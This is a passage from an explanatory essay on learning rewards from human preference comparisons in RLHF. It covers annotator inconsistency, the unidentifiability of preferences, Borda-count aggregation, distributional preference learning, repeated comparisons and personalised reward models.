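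Suppose Eve gives about 90 to any request that involves harm to children, while Finn gives 20 to a mild one and 95 to a severe one. Finn is drawing a sensible distinction, but his ratings vary more within the theme, so the filter is more likely to remove him. His average is also lower, at 57.5. A population of Eves and Finns would therefore produce the pattern that Ghafouri and colleagues found, in which more "inconsistent" annotators gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), even if everyone's views were stable. This may not explain the whole correlation, but it means that the filter could remove people whose views are settled.

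Dropping annotators whose scores change could also exclude people who are still making up their minds. The annotator who gave 63 and 85 to the reply about insurrection probably cares about the issue, and Ghafouri and colleagues count her preference as genuine. A rule that dropped anyone whose scores moved by 15 points would drop her and keep a dogmatist who had never considered the other side. If she sees merit in both sides, her answer may depend on which one she has just been thinking about, and averaging several of her answers would represent her better than deleting them.

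In their analysis, age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a filter probably wouldn't remove any one demographic group. But it would remove permissive annotators disproportionately. It would also suppress some systematic disagreement, because traits did help to predict the ratings themselves. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate requests as more harmful, while liberal, male or more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the model included interactions between traits.

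Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet whether filtering or down-weighting annotators would produce a better reward model. Their less drastic suggestions are easier to defend. Repeating 5% of items in a job with 10,000 annotations would, by their estimate, add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers could also give annotators an "unsure" option. They could then find the questions that nearly everyone answers erratically and rewrite them, without removing any annotators.

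### How the same choices fit opposite preferences

Now suppose Ann is consistent. She picks the shorter reply in 95 of 100 comparisons and would do so again next week. She would make the same choices if she liked short replies or if she valued thorough ones but was too impatient to read them while working through a long list.

No amount of observation can settle this by itself, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove. They describe a person with two components. Her *reward function* R represents what she wants, and her *planner* p turns what she wants into behaviour, including all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour in every situation, or *policy*, is π, so

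p(R) = π

An observer sees only Ann's policy, π. For any reward function R, some planner produces π, because a planner can ignore R and simply output π. So everything Ann does is compatible with every possible set of wants. The proof holds even if the observer knows π completely, so more data wouldn't help.

It is natural to reply that we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work either, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Once a program can describe Ann's behaviour, it needs very little extra to express any of these absurd theories:

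- Ann wants nothing, and her planner just produces π.
- Ann is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does, so R is 1 for each action she takes and 0 for every other action.
- Ann wants the reverse of that, and always picks the action she likes least.

A believable theory has to describe her impatience, forgetfulness and other biases as well as her goals, so it needs a longer program. And every believable theory has a twin of about the same length in which she has the opposite goals and systematically works against them. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a small example. Add a factor k for how reliably someone picks the reply she prefers:

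P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(r(A) − r(B))))

Ann picks the short reply 95% of the time if k = 1 and she scores it 3 points higher than the long one, or if k = −1 and she scores it 3 points lower.

The argument about simplicity is less rigorous than the basic theorem. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the believable theory is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that this won't happen in a "reasonable" language, a term with no agreed definition.

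To choose between these theories, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's goals or ways of planning that don't follow from observing them. RLHF already makes one by assuming that k is positive. We might also assume that people choose better when they have longer to think, or that they are mostly sincere when they describe their own weaknesses. Asking Ann what she wants still requires such assumptions, because her answer is more behaviour to interpret. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that humans share many of these assumptions. The consistency tests also depend on them, because when we treat a swing from 100 to 0 between two descriptions of the same sabotage as a failure, we assume that nobody's values really depend on the phrase "boron levels".

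*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) favours a more general assumption called *resource rationality*, that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and mental effort. A system that made this assumption would give more weight to choices Ann made after longer deliberation, and could often infer her goal from a failed plan. It would also have reason to reject the theory that she works against herself.

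Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related proposal, which explains biases as efficient behaviour in the environments where humans evolved. They thought it would be extremely difficult to apply, and objected that it equates what humans want with what evolution selected for. Resource rationality doesn't obviously make that assumption, but it does require one about how much effort each decision deserved. For example, Ann's haste might mean that she didn't care about length, or that she was on her ninetieth comparison.

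### What a single scale loses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to make Ann's preferences the target for an AI system, even if a developer knew them exactly. They criticise a group of views they call *preferentist*. On these views, people roughly maximise a utility function, rational agents should do so, and an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user or the combined preferences of everyone it serves.

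One objection is that a preference is only a ranking and doesn't include the reasons behind it, so it can be a poor guide to new cases. Suppose Ann prefers short replies. If that is because she reads them on her phone, she may want longer ones at her desk, but if she thinks padding is disrespectful to the reader, she will want short ones everywhere. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from values such as honesty, humour and health, and that a system has to understand these values to extend the preferences in ways people would endorse.

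Some preferences also concern how events relate over time. The usual reward function adds up a separate score for each step, so it can't easily represent the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each step includes earlier promises. A utility function over whole histories can represent that wish, but it is so flexible that absurd explanations of behavior become possible again. A shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, or she may have a utility function that values only that exact sequence of purchases.

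Utility functions also assume that a person can compare any two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If she did consider them equally good, a slightly higher salary abroad should make her prefer to move. If she still has no preference, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are *incomplete*. Experiments that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite suggest that people have such gaps.

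A single number per option can't represent two options that a person considers neither equal nor ranked, because any two numbers are one or the other. Ranges can represent this. Suppose that, for someone deciding whether to move, staying is worth between 4 and 7 and moving between 5 and 6, and she prefers an option only if its whole range lies above the other's. Then she prefers neither, and adding 0.1 to both ends of one range doesn't change that, although it would break a tie between equal options. Another approach is to keep a separate score for each value, such as freedom and security, without adding them up. A reward model trained on forced choices loses this information, because annotators have to pick an option even when they can't compare the two.

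Some decision theorists think incomplete preferences are irrational because they let other people exploit you. Suppose our emigrant already has the place abroad at the higher salary. She agrees to swap it for staying at home, since she has no preference between them. She then agrees to swap staying at home for the place abroad at the original, lower salary, for the same reason. She is now worse off by her own standards than when she started.

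Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, following the philosopher Elliott Thornley, reply that she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. Having given up the higher salary, she refuses the lower one. Her choices then depend on what she gave up earlier, which the best-developed argument for completeness rules out. But the rule is easy to follow and protects her from the loss, so it is hard to see why rationality would require her to rank everything.

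If a person is entitled to have no preference between some options, an AI system that assigns its own scores to them on her behalf could do harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that treat particular careers or social arrangements as best and steer people towards them before those people have formed a preference.

### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, weighs the values against each other as far as she can in that context, and acts on the resulting ranking, which may be incomplete. The researchers accept that a single score is adequate for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost.

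They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead aim to meet the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant would remain uncertain about what its user wants and would not pretend to know the answer to a choice she finds hard. It would respect the values behind her requests and refuse to harm other people for her. They argue that RLHF already resembles this more than its usual description suggests, because annotators often judge replies by criteria like truthfulness and harmlessness, not by what they would personally enjoy.

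Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a broadly *contractualist* way of setting these standards, in which the people affected by a kind of AI system negotiate the norms it should follow. Self-driving cars and personal assistants would therefore have different norms. The researchers think people are more likely to agree on such norms than on a single scale for ranking every outcome. Where a system hardly affects anyone else, they think its users can decide for themselves how it should behave.

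This proposal suits moral and social questions better than matters of taste. A standard of good assistance can determine how long replies to Ann should be only by requiring the assistant to find out what she likes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences, so it would need something like the personal score r(x, i).

Negotiated standards are also vulnerable to non-attitudes. Negotiating them requires asking people which principles they accept, and Ghafouri and colleagues warn that most will agree that an AI system should "respect autonomy" without having seriously considered the idea. People might also respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". Deliberation might help them form real views, but a developer would need to check whether it had done so.

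### Why preferences may still be the best evidence

An important advantage of relying on preferences is that it is less paternalistic than the alternatives. If a developer decides that Ann's choices don't reflect her values, he needs other evidence of what her values are. He could use other things she has said or done, but then he is only weighing some of her preferences against others. Otherwise he has to rely on somebody else's idea of what is good for her. If he accepts her choices as they are, she can like short replies without justifying it, and can correct the system by choosing differently.

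This argument is most convincing for matters of taste, where other people are rarely in a position to tell Ann that she is wrong about what she likes. It is weaker when someone's circumstances have restricted what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's observation that preferences adapt to what is available, so a person may stop wanting something because she has never been able to have it. Satisfying her remaining preferences doesn't seem especially respectful. It also doesn't seem paternalistic to doubt a choice that an annotator made in a few seconds if she would reverse it after reading both replies properly.

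The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences carry information about people's values and can serve as proxies for them. A defender of preferences can accept that and still insist that a designer's opinion about what Ann ought to value can't override her hasty judgment, though her own later and better-informed judgment can. For reply length, the developer could show her both versions when she has time to read them, and believe her if she still picks the short one.

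## What one reward learned from everyone represents

Even if every annotator reported a settled preference, it would still be unclear what a reward model learns from their pooled answers. When Ann and Ben disagreed about one pair of replies, the gap between the fitted scores followed the split in their votes. But a reward model has to score many replies at once, and there may be no set of scores that fits all the votes. In that case, the replies with the highest scores are not always the ones that benefit people most on average.

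### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't given to the reward model. One example is the annotator's identity. Another is the day of the week, if her preferences vary with it. The question itself is hidden context if a developer asks some annotators which reply is more helpful and others which is less harmful, then merges their answers without recording who was asked which. Momentary lapses of attention also count, since the reward model's data doesn't include them.

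The value of reply a when the hidden context is z is u(a, z). An annotator picks whichever reply has the higher value given z, and tosses a coin if they are equal. The developer doesn't see z and, with enough data, learns only p(a, b), the share of all comparisons between a and b in which annotators pick a.

### Fitted scores follow the Borda count

The *Borda count* is an old voting rule in which each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival she ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use an equivalent version for comparisons:

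BC(a) = the average of p(a, b) over all replies b

The Borda count of a reply *a* is the average chance that *a* beats another reply, where a reply compared with itself counts as 1/2. If annotators compare every pair equally often and the data is unlimited, the Bradley-Terry model provably scores *a* above *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count.

The proof starts from the scores that make the observed choices most likely. With these scores, the predicted number of wins for each reply equals its actual number. The predicted number for reply a is the sum of its Bradley-Terry probabilities of beating each of the other replies. This sum rises with r(a), so a reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins and a higher Borda count.

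The resulting ranking can be surprising. In one of their examples, three replies have different values to different users:

| Reply | Value to users | Average value | Borda count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A has by far the highest average value and beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons. But B beats C in 90% of comparisons, which gives B the most wins overall and therefore the highest score. B's fitted score is about 0.15 above A's, so the model predicts that B will beat A about 54% of the time, although users chose A 60% of the time. A single list of scores can't reproduce all three results, so the fit gets one backwards to come closer on the others.

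### When the score matches average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

To put numbers on this, suppose that seeing the information costs 80% of users 1 and benefits the other 20% by 10. The average effect of showing it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2. But only 20% of users choose to see it, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.35, against 0.65 for hiding it. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. The result would be the same if the poorer students gained 1,000, because each of them can still only answer that she prefers to see it. (If users chose by the Bradley-Terry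 formula instead of always picking what they value more, showing the information would win about 42% of comparisons, which is still a loss.)

Averaging a reply's percentile in each person's own ranking also gives its Borda count. A reply's average value instead takes into account how much each person gains or loses. Percentiles limit the influence of extreme preferences, since a reply can't rank higher than first however much someone needs it. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this could be good or bad. It hurts the students who need the grant, but a system that gave full weight to extreme preferences could cater to a few people with dangerous ones.

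They also prove that the two rankings agree under certain conditions, which concern how far each person's value for a reply departs from that reply's average. It is enough for these departures to be independent from one reply to the next, to follow the same distribution for every reply, and to be able to differ by small amounts. Careless misjudgments might roughly meet these conditions, but differences in taste usually won't. Someone who likes one short reply probably likes other short replies too, so her departures aren't independent. The grant information also divides people far more than a generic paragraph about deadlines would, so its departures follow a different distribution.

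The ranking can also change with the set of replies that annotators happen to compare. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two groups of equal size:

| Reply | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the third reply makes up 2% of the replies sampled for comparison, the second gets the highest score, but at 4% the first overtakes it, even though nobody's preferences have changed. The first reply does better than the second against the third, so its score rises relative to the second's when the third appears more often. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct this.

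In another of their examples, users disagree about the length of summaries. One third strongly prefer long ones (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), one third strongly prefer short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 in value, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries have the highest Borda count, by 50.2% to 49.9%. Despite the tiny margin, a language model trained to raise the score would learn to favour them. Ann and Ben could both get replies of a length that neither likes much.

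To see how often sampling matters outside invented examples, Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each answer, then calculated the Borda counts under different assumptions about which answers people would compare. Changing those assumptions could alter the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. A fairly modest change was often enough. But the respondents never made these comparisons, and the values come from a model of how people answer surveys. The result suggests that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but the 20% isn't an estimate of how often it affects RLHF.

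### Why annotators might misreport

The Borda count also gives people a reason to lie. Suppose three annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, A, C. If all five are honest, A has a Borda count of 0.70 and B has 0.63. Now suppose the two who prefer B start to pick C over A whenever they compare the two, although they think C is the worst reply. A's count falls to 0.57 while B's stays at 0.63, so B wins.

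Annotators can gain by exaggerating how bad reply A is, even if they compare A and B honestly, because a reply's score depends on its results against every other reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Dummett's work on the Borda count for this kind of incentive, but they don't test whether annotators respond to it.

Few paid annotators seem likely to misreport their preferences to sway the result, because one person among thousands has little influence and would need to guess which replies are close rivals. The incentive is stronger when the annotators are also the users, or when an organised group wants a chatbot to take its side on a political question. Such a group could make the most popular opposing answer lose to replies that hardly anyone likes.

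### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the range is a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. The chance that a beats b is then

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The loss for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, a wins 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, it wins only 64% of the time. Another version of the method doesn't assume a bell shape. It gives each reply a probability of having each of ten evenly spaced scores.

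The model can learn these ranges by comparing each reply with many others. A reply that wins about half its comparisons against both very good and very bad replies is unlikely to have a fixed, middling score. In a simulation, Siththaranjan and colleagues numbered the options from 0 to 1. Everyone valued options below 0.8 at their number. For options from 0.8 up, half the people valued them at twice their number and half at zero. An ordinary reward model ranked option 0.9 as middling, although its average value was higher than that of any lower-numbered option. The distributional models gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8, which identified them as the ones people disagreed about.

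To summarise how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they calculate

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each reply)

An r² of 1 would mean that the replies account for all the variation in value, and a lower r² means that hidden context accounts for more of it. The measure was tested on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, where annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness.

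| Training data | r² with a normal curve | r² with ten fixed scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² is lowest when the data mixes two unlabelled criteria, but Siththaranjan and colleagues had deliberately strengthened this effect. In the original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were meant to provoke harmful behaviour, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. They therefore had a language model, GPT-3.5, relabel half the data by the opposite criterion. When it used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The test shows that the method can detect a large conflict, but it doesn't measure how much hidden context ordinary preference data contains.

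A single r² figure is also hard to interpret. The two versions give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness data, so the figure depends heavily on the assumed shape. It would also fall if the replies in a dataset were more similar in quality, even if people disagreed no more than before, because the mean scores would vary less.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the ranges to make a reward model more cautious. They tested 187 "jailbreak" prompts, designed to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and paired a safe reply to each with a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply in 25.1% of cases. The distributional models did worse when judged by their mean scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Scoring each reply near the bottom of its range (at the first percentile) lowered those rates to 20.3% and 13.4%, while accuracy at judging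 helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's. This method penalises a harmful reply that does very well on helpfulness and very badly on harmlessness, because such a reply has a wide range.

That caution makes sense when the low scores come from a safety criterion, but it makes less sense for matters of taste. If some users love a joke and others hate it, scoring by the bottom of the range favours a bland alternative that nobody minds.

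The method also doesn't identify who disagrees. It might learn that short replies have a wide range of scores, but not that Ann's score is near the top and Ben's near the bottom. Its loss treats the scores of two replies as independent draws, so it doesn't capture that people who dislike short replies tend to like long ones. A wide range also doesn't show whether people differ in taste, follow different instructions or make mistakes. A developer could use the method to find replies that deserve a closer look, as Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend. To give Ann what she likes, the developer would need a model that uses information about her.

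### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Distributional preference learning is meant to extract more information from anonymous comparisons, but the information they contain is limited. Suppose 60% of users score reply A 2 points higher than reply B, and the other 40% score A 5 points lower than B. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first group picks A 88.1% of the time and the second picks it 0.7% of the time. If each user makes one comparison, A wins 53.1% of the comparisons. Yet the average score difference is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, which favours B.

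Suppose instead that every user scores A 0.125 higher than B. A again wins 53.1% of comparisons. B is better on average in the first population, while A is better in this one, but a developer with one anonymous comparison from each user can't tell the two populations apart, even with a billion users.

The strength of the minority's preference disappears because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the gap between scores grows. Someone who scores A 3 points lower than B picks A 4.7% of the time, and someone who scores it 5 points lower picks it 0.7% of the time, so the much larger gap lowers the win rate by only four percentage points. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the problem would go away if the chance of a choice rose linearly with the score, because the average win rate would then reveal the average score.

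Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average score from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved a version for people who always pick what they value more. The new proof covers any model in which the chance of a choice changes smoothly with the scores. In a simple form of it, we multiply everyone's scores in any population by 100, then add enough completely indifferent people to make up 99% of the total. The average scores stay the same, but 99% of the comparisons are now coin tosses, so every win rate is within half a percentage point of 50%. Larger multipliers, with enough indifferent people to keep the averages unchanged, bring the data as close to pure coin tosses as we like. Since we could do this to populations with opposite rankings, a method that worked for all of them would have to produce opposite rankings from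 practically the same data.

They also show that a very broad class of statistical methods can't recover how much people's score differences vary, so anonymous data doesn't generally reveal the size of the disagreement either. Distributional preference learning can estimate it only by assuming a particular form for the scores and treating them as independent between replies, so its ranges are only as reliable as those assumptions.

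The proof with the multiplier relies on a few people having enormous scores, so one might hope that the problem is minor when scores are limited. Gölz and colleagues calculate how bad it can be. They let each user value each option between 0 and 1, and multiply the differences by a number β before applying the Bradley-Terry formula. They then define *distortion* as the best achievable average value divided by the average value a method actually achieves, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

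(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

With β = 5, a user picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. The formula gives 2.53, so even the best method might achieve only about 40% of the possible average value. In the worst case, a small minority greatly values one option and the majority slightly prefers all the others, with the two groups balanced so that every comparison splits evenly. The developer can then only guess which option is the valuable one.

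The guarantee for RLHF is weaker. Gölz and colleagues prove that, without the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of the same formula, or about 6.4 when β is 5. With the penalty, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. They show that a different way of combining the comparisons achieves the best possible guarantee. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much value RLHF loses on real data.

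A developer also has a reason to doubt that the average score is the right measure to use. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of −5 means that someone chooses B very reliably. She might do so because the choice matters a great deal to her, or because she can easily see a difference that she hardly cares about. Adding her −5 to someone else's +2 treats reliability as if it measured importance. We know from outside the data that poorer students have more at stake in the Pell Grant, but comparisons alone can't establish that. Still, a developer can doubt average scores and care that 40% of users in one population firmly prefer the reply that lost, while nobody in the other has much of a preference.

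### Asking the same person again

A second answer from each user is enough to tell these two populations apart. Suppose everyone compares A and B twice, and the first choice doesn't influence the second.

| Population | A both times | B both times | One of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% at +2, 40% at −5 | 46.6% | 40.3% | 13.1% |
| Everyone at +0.125 | 28.2% | 22.0% | 49.8% |

A wins 53.1% of all comparisons in both rows. But when asked a second time, users with firm and opposite preferences mostly repeat their answers, while about half of those who are nearly indifferent switch. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs to know which two answers came from the same person, but not who that person is. If the developer pools the answers without that link, the second round only gives the same 53.1% again.

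Shirali and colleagues use this idea to estimate how much people disagree. Let J₁ be the chance that a random user picks A twice, and J₂ the chance that she picks A and then B. Their sum is A's overall win rate, so

J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the variance of the win rate between users. In the mixed population this is 0.466 − 0.531² = 0.18, and in the uniform one it is zero. Dividing by the square of the Bradley-Terry curve's slope at the average score difference gives an approximate variance for the differences themselves. The approximation can be rough when people are far apart. In the mixed population it gives about 4, even if we supply the correct average difference, while the true variance is 11.8.

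For this method, the developer collects pairs of different comparisons by the same person, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The developer trains a model to predict both choices jointly, then applies it to the case where the two comparisons are identical. Shirali and colleagues use the resulting estimate of variance to correct direct preference optimisation. In a simulation with three types of user, the ordinary method favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected one moved towards the replies with the highest average score.

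Shirali and colleagues also consider a developer who can get an answer from every type of user about every pair of replies. If the types are equally common, the developer can learn the average of their scores using only the cases where every type picks the same reply. Suppose one type scores A 2 higher than B and another scores it 5 lower. They both pick A about 0.6% of the time and both pick B about 11.8% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio between those rates is −3, which is 2 − 5, or twice the average difference. But this method discards the cases where the types disagree, which make up 88% of the total in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that adjusts the language model directly from such data and reliably finds the right answer has to discard every disagreement. A developer who wants to use those cases can first train a separate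 reward model for each type and then average the scores.

Two answers per person can separate the populations in the table, but they aren't always enough to rank the options. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many answers are enough. They want to recover the ranking of AI models by average score, where each user has her own score for each model on each task. They suppose that, for each sampled user and task, the user compares the same two models several times.

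Aiyer and Shao prove that a number of repeats proportional to log(1/Δ) is necessary and sufficient, where Δ is the smallest gap in average score between any two models. Halving the gap therefore adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each user's score difference within its allowed limits and averages the results, needs at least on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so halving the gap roughly quadruples that minimum. Its estimates are biased because a user whose true difference is at the upper limit can be underestimated but never overestimated.

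Their better methods rely on a formula for the score difference in terms of p, the chance that a user picks A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

Here p³ is the chance that the user picks A three times in a row, and similarly for the other powers. If each user makes d comparisons, a developer can estimate the first d terms without bias, and the rest shrink exponentially as d grows. One method adds these terms up using a simple rule. If a user picks A in W of her d comparisons, the estimate of her score difference is

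(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where an empty sum counts as zero. Someone who picks A in four out of five comparisons gets 2.08 − 1 = 1.08, and someone who picks it every time gets 2.28. (The usual estimate for her would be infinite.)

This rule wrongly favours A in the population with 60% at +2 and 40% at −5 until each user has made ten comparisons, however many users there are. The minority's preference is much stronger than the majority's, but this only shows in long runs of identical choices. Other methods might need fewer repeats in this case. Aiyer and Shao also describe a method that chooses at random how many comparisons to use from each person. A few people still have to answer many times, but the average in their simulations was between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person.

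Existing data falls well short of this. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose between replies from two anonymous AI models. Aiyer and Shao note that its January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Even a single user's votes may not be repeats in the required sense, because each vote can involve a new prompt and a different pair of models.

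Gölz and colleagues observe that the site's leaderboard fits a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone's votes, so it has the same weakness as a pooled reward, and the top-ranked model may not be the one that gives users the most value on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. This could affect the ranking too, because the fit depends on which models people compare.

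Asking for more repeats would cost money and try people's patience. It would also make it less likely that each answer is independent of the last, as the estimate assumes. Someone who compares the same two replies ten times will probably remember what she chose, and if she repeats it to be consistent, the estimate will greatly overstate the strength of her preference. Repeating a question after a delay, or mixing it with others, might reduce the problem, but Aiyer and Shao's experiments use simulated answers, so they don't test this.

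## Learning a separate reward for each person

A developer who knows which answers came from the same person can fit a personal score r(x, i) and use it to predict what that person will choose next. Most people supply too few answers to train a separate reward model for each of them. In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) dropped everyone with fewer than six conversations from the PRISM ratings, and the remaining 1,287 people still averaged only about six each, so few that a neural network trained on one person's conversations would mostly memorise them.

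Practical designs therefore learn most of the reward from everyone's answers and store only a little about each person, such as a group label, a few numbers or a written description. What they store affects how many answers a new user has to give, which tastes the system can represent, and whether users can read and correct the information about them.

### Ideal points and recommender systems

In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed what is now called the *ideal-point model*. Imagine coffees laid out on a map by strength and sweetness. Each person also has a point on the map, which is the coffee she would like best, and she tends to choose whichever coffee is closer to it. If her ideal point is a, then

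P(A over B) = h(dist(B, a)² − dist(A, a)²)

where h is an increasing function that turns the gap into a probability. If h is the logistic curve, this is the Bradley-Terry model with minus the squared distance as the score. But the score now depends on a, so two people can rank the same coffees in opposite orders without either of them making errors. The model can also represent a taste for something in between, like coffee that is neither bitter nor syrupy.

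Recommender systems use a similar idea. A common method gives every film and every viewer a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. The system learns the numbers from viewers' past ratings, so nobody has to decide what they mean. This works because thousands of people rate the same film. A chatbot's reply is usually new, so a personal reward model has to compute the reply's numbers from its text.

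### Group labels

A system could store only which group a person belongs to, such as her age band, her country or a cluster that an algorithm found. This works even for someone who has never rated anything, but it treats her as a typical member of the group. Suppose 60% of a group prefer short replies, as Ann does, and 40% prefer long ones, as Ben does. A system that uses only the group should give everyone short replies, which will be wrong for 40% of them. If it instead shows each person one short and one long reply and goes by her choice, it will be right for 95% of them, since Ann and Ben each pick their favourite 95% of the time.

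Real groups may be even less informative. In the PluriHarms ratings, personal traits explained very little of the variation. Using a similar person's reward model doesn't seem to help much either. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated newcomer the reward model of the existing user whose choices were most similar, and these models did only slightly better than a pooled reward.

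A label can still provide a reasonable first guess about a person's tastes. But stereotyping gets worse if the system never checks that guess against what the person chooses.

### A vector inferred from a few choices

*Variational preference learning*, which Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses two networks. An encoder converts some of a person's past comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, and estimates the uncertainty in those numbers. A second network then scores each reply x as r(x, z). Developers train the two networks together, so z learns to capture information that helps predict people's choices. The system can run a new person's first few comparisons through the encoder without retraining either network.

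*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in this method. The encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons, so a model built to read 20 can't use the first five from a new user. The second network can also learn to ignore z, a failure called *posterior collapse*, which turns the personal reward back into a pooled one. In a simulated kitchen where one user wanted the robot to open a microwave and another wanted it to move a kettle, the method predicted their choices correctly 50.4% of the time, about the same as guessing.

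### PAL and its prototypes

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, go back to ideal points. Their method learns a shared map f that gives each reply a position, together with K *prototypes*, which are the ideal points of K imaginary people. A real person's ideal point is a blend of these:

a = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_K p_K

Her weights w can't be negative and must add up to one. For each training comparison, the method blends the prototypes using that person's current weights and predicts her choice. If the prediction is off, it adjusts the map, the prototypes and her weights. The method learns the map and prototypes from everyone's data, but each person's weights only from her own. For a new person, it keeps the map and prototypes fixed and fits only her K weights.

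Suppose K = 2 and the map places replies on a line by length. The prototype at 0 represents a taste for very short replies, and the one at 2 represents a taste for very long ones. A short reply sits at 0.25, a medium one at 1 and a long one at 1.75. Someone who puts weight w on the first prototype has her ideal point at 2(1 − w), and she scores the short reply 3(2w − 1) higher than the long one. Ann, with w = 1, gets her usual gap of +3, and Ben, with w = 0, gets −3.

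Now Gail joins. She compares short and long replies ten times and picks the short one seven times. The weight that fits best satisfies

1 / (1 + exp(−3(2w − 1))) = 0.7

which gives w = 0.64 and an ideal point of 0.72. That is closer to the medium reply than to the short one. The model therefore predicts that she would pick a medium reply over a short one 53% of the time and over a long one 73% of the time, although she has never been shown a medium reply. (Ten answers are still weak evidence. Someone with no preference would pick the short reply at least seven times in ten about 17% of the time.)

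Before Gail answers anything, PAL can give her the average of everyone's weights. If there are as many people like Ann as like Ben, she starts at w = 0.5 and gets medium replies, which suit neither group very well.

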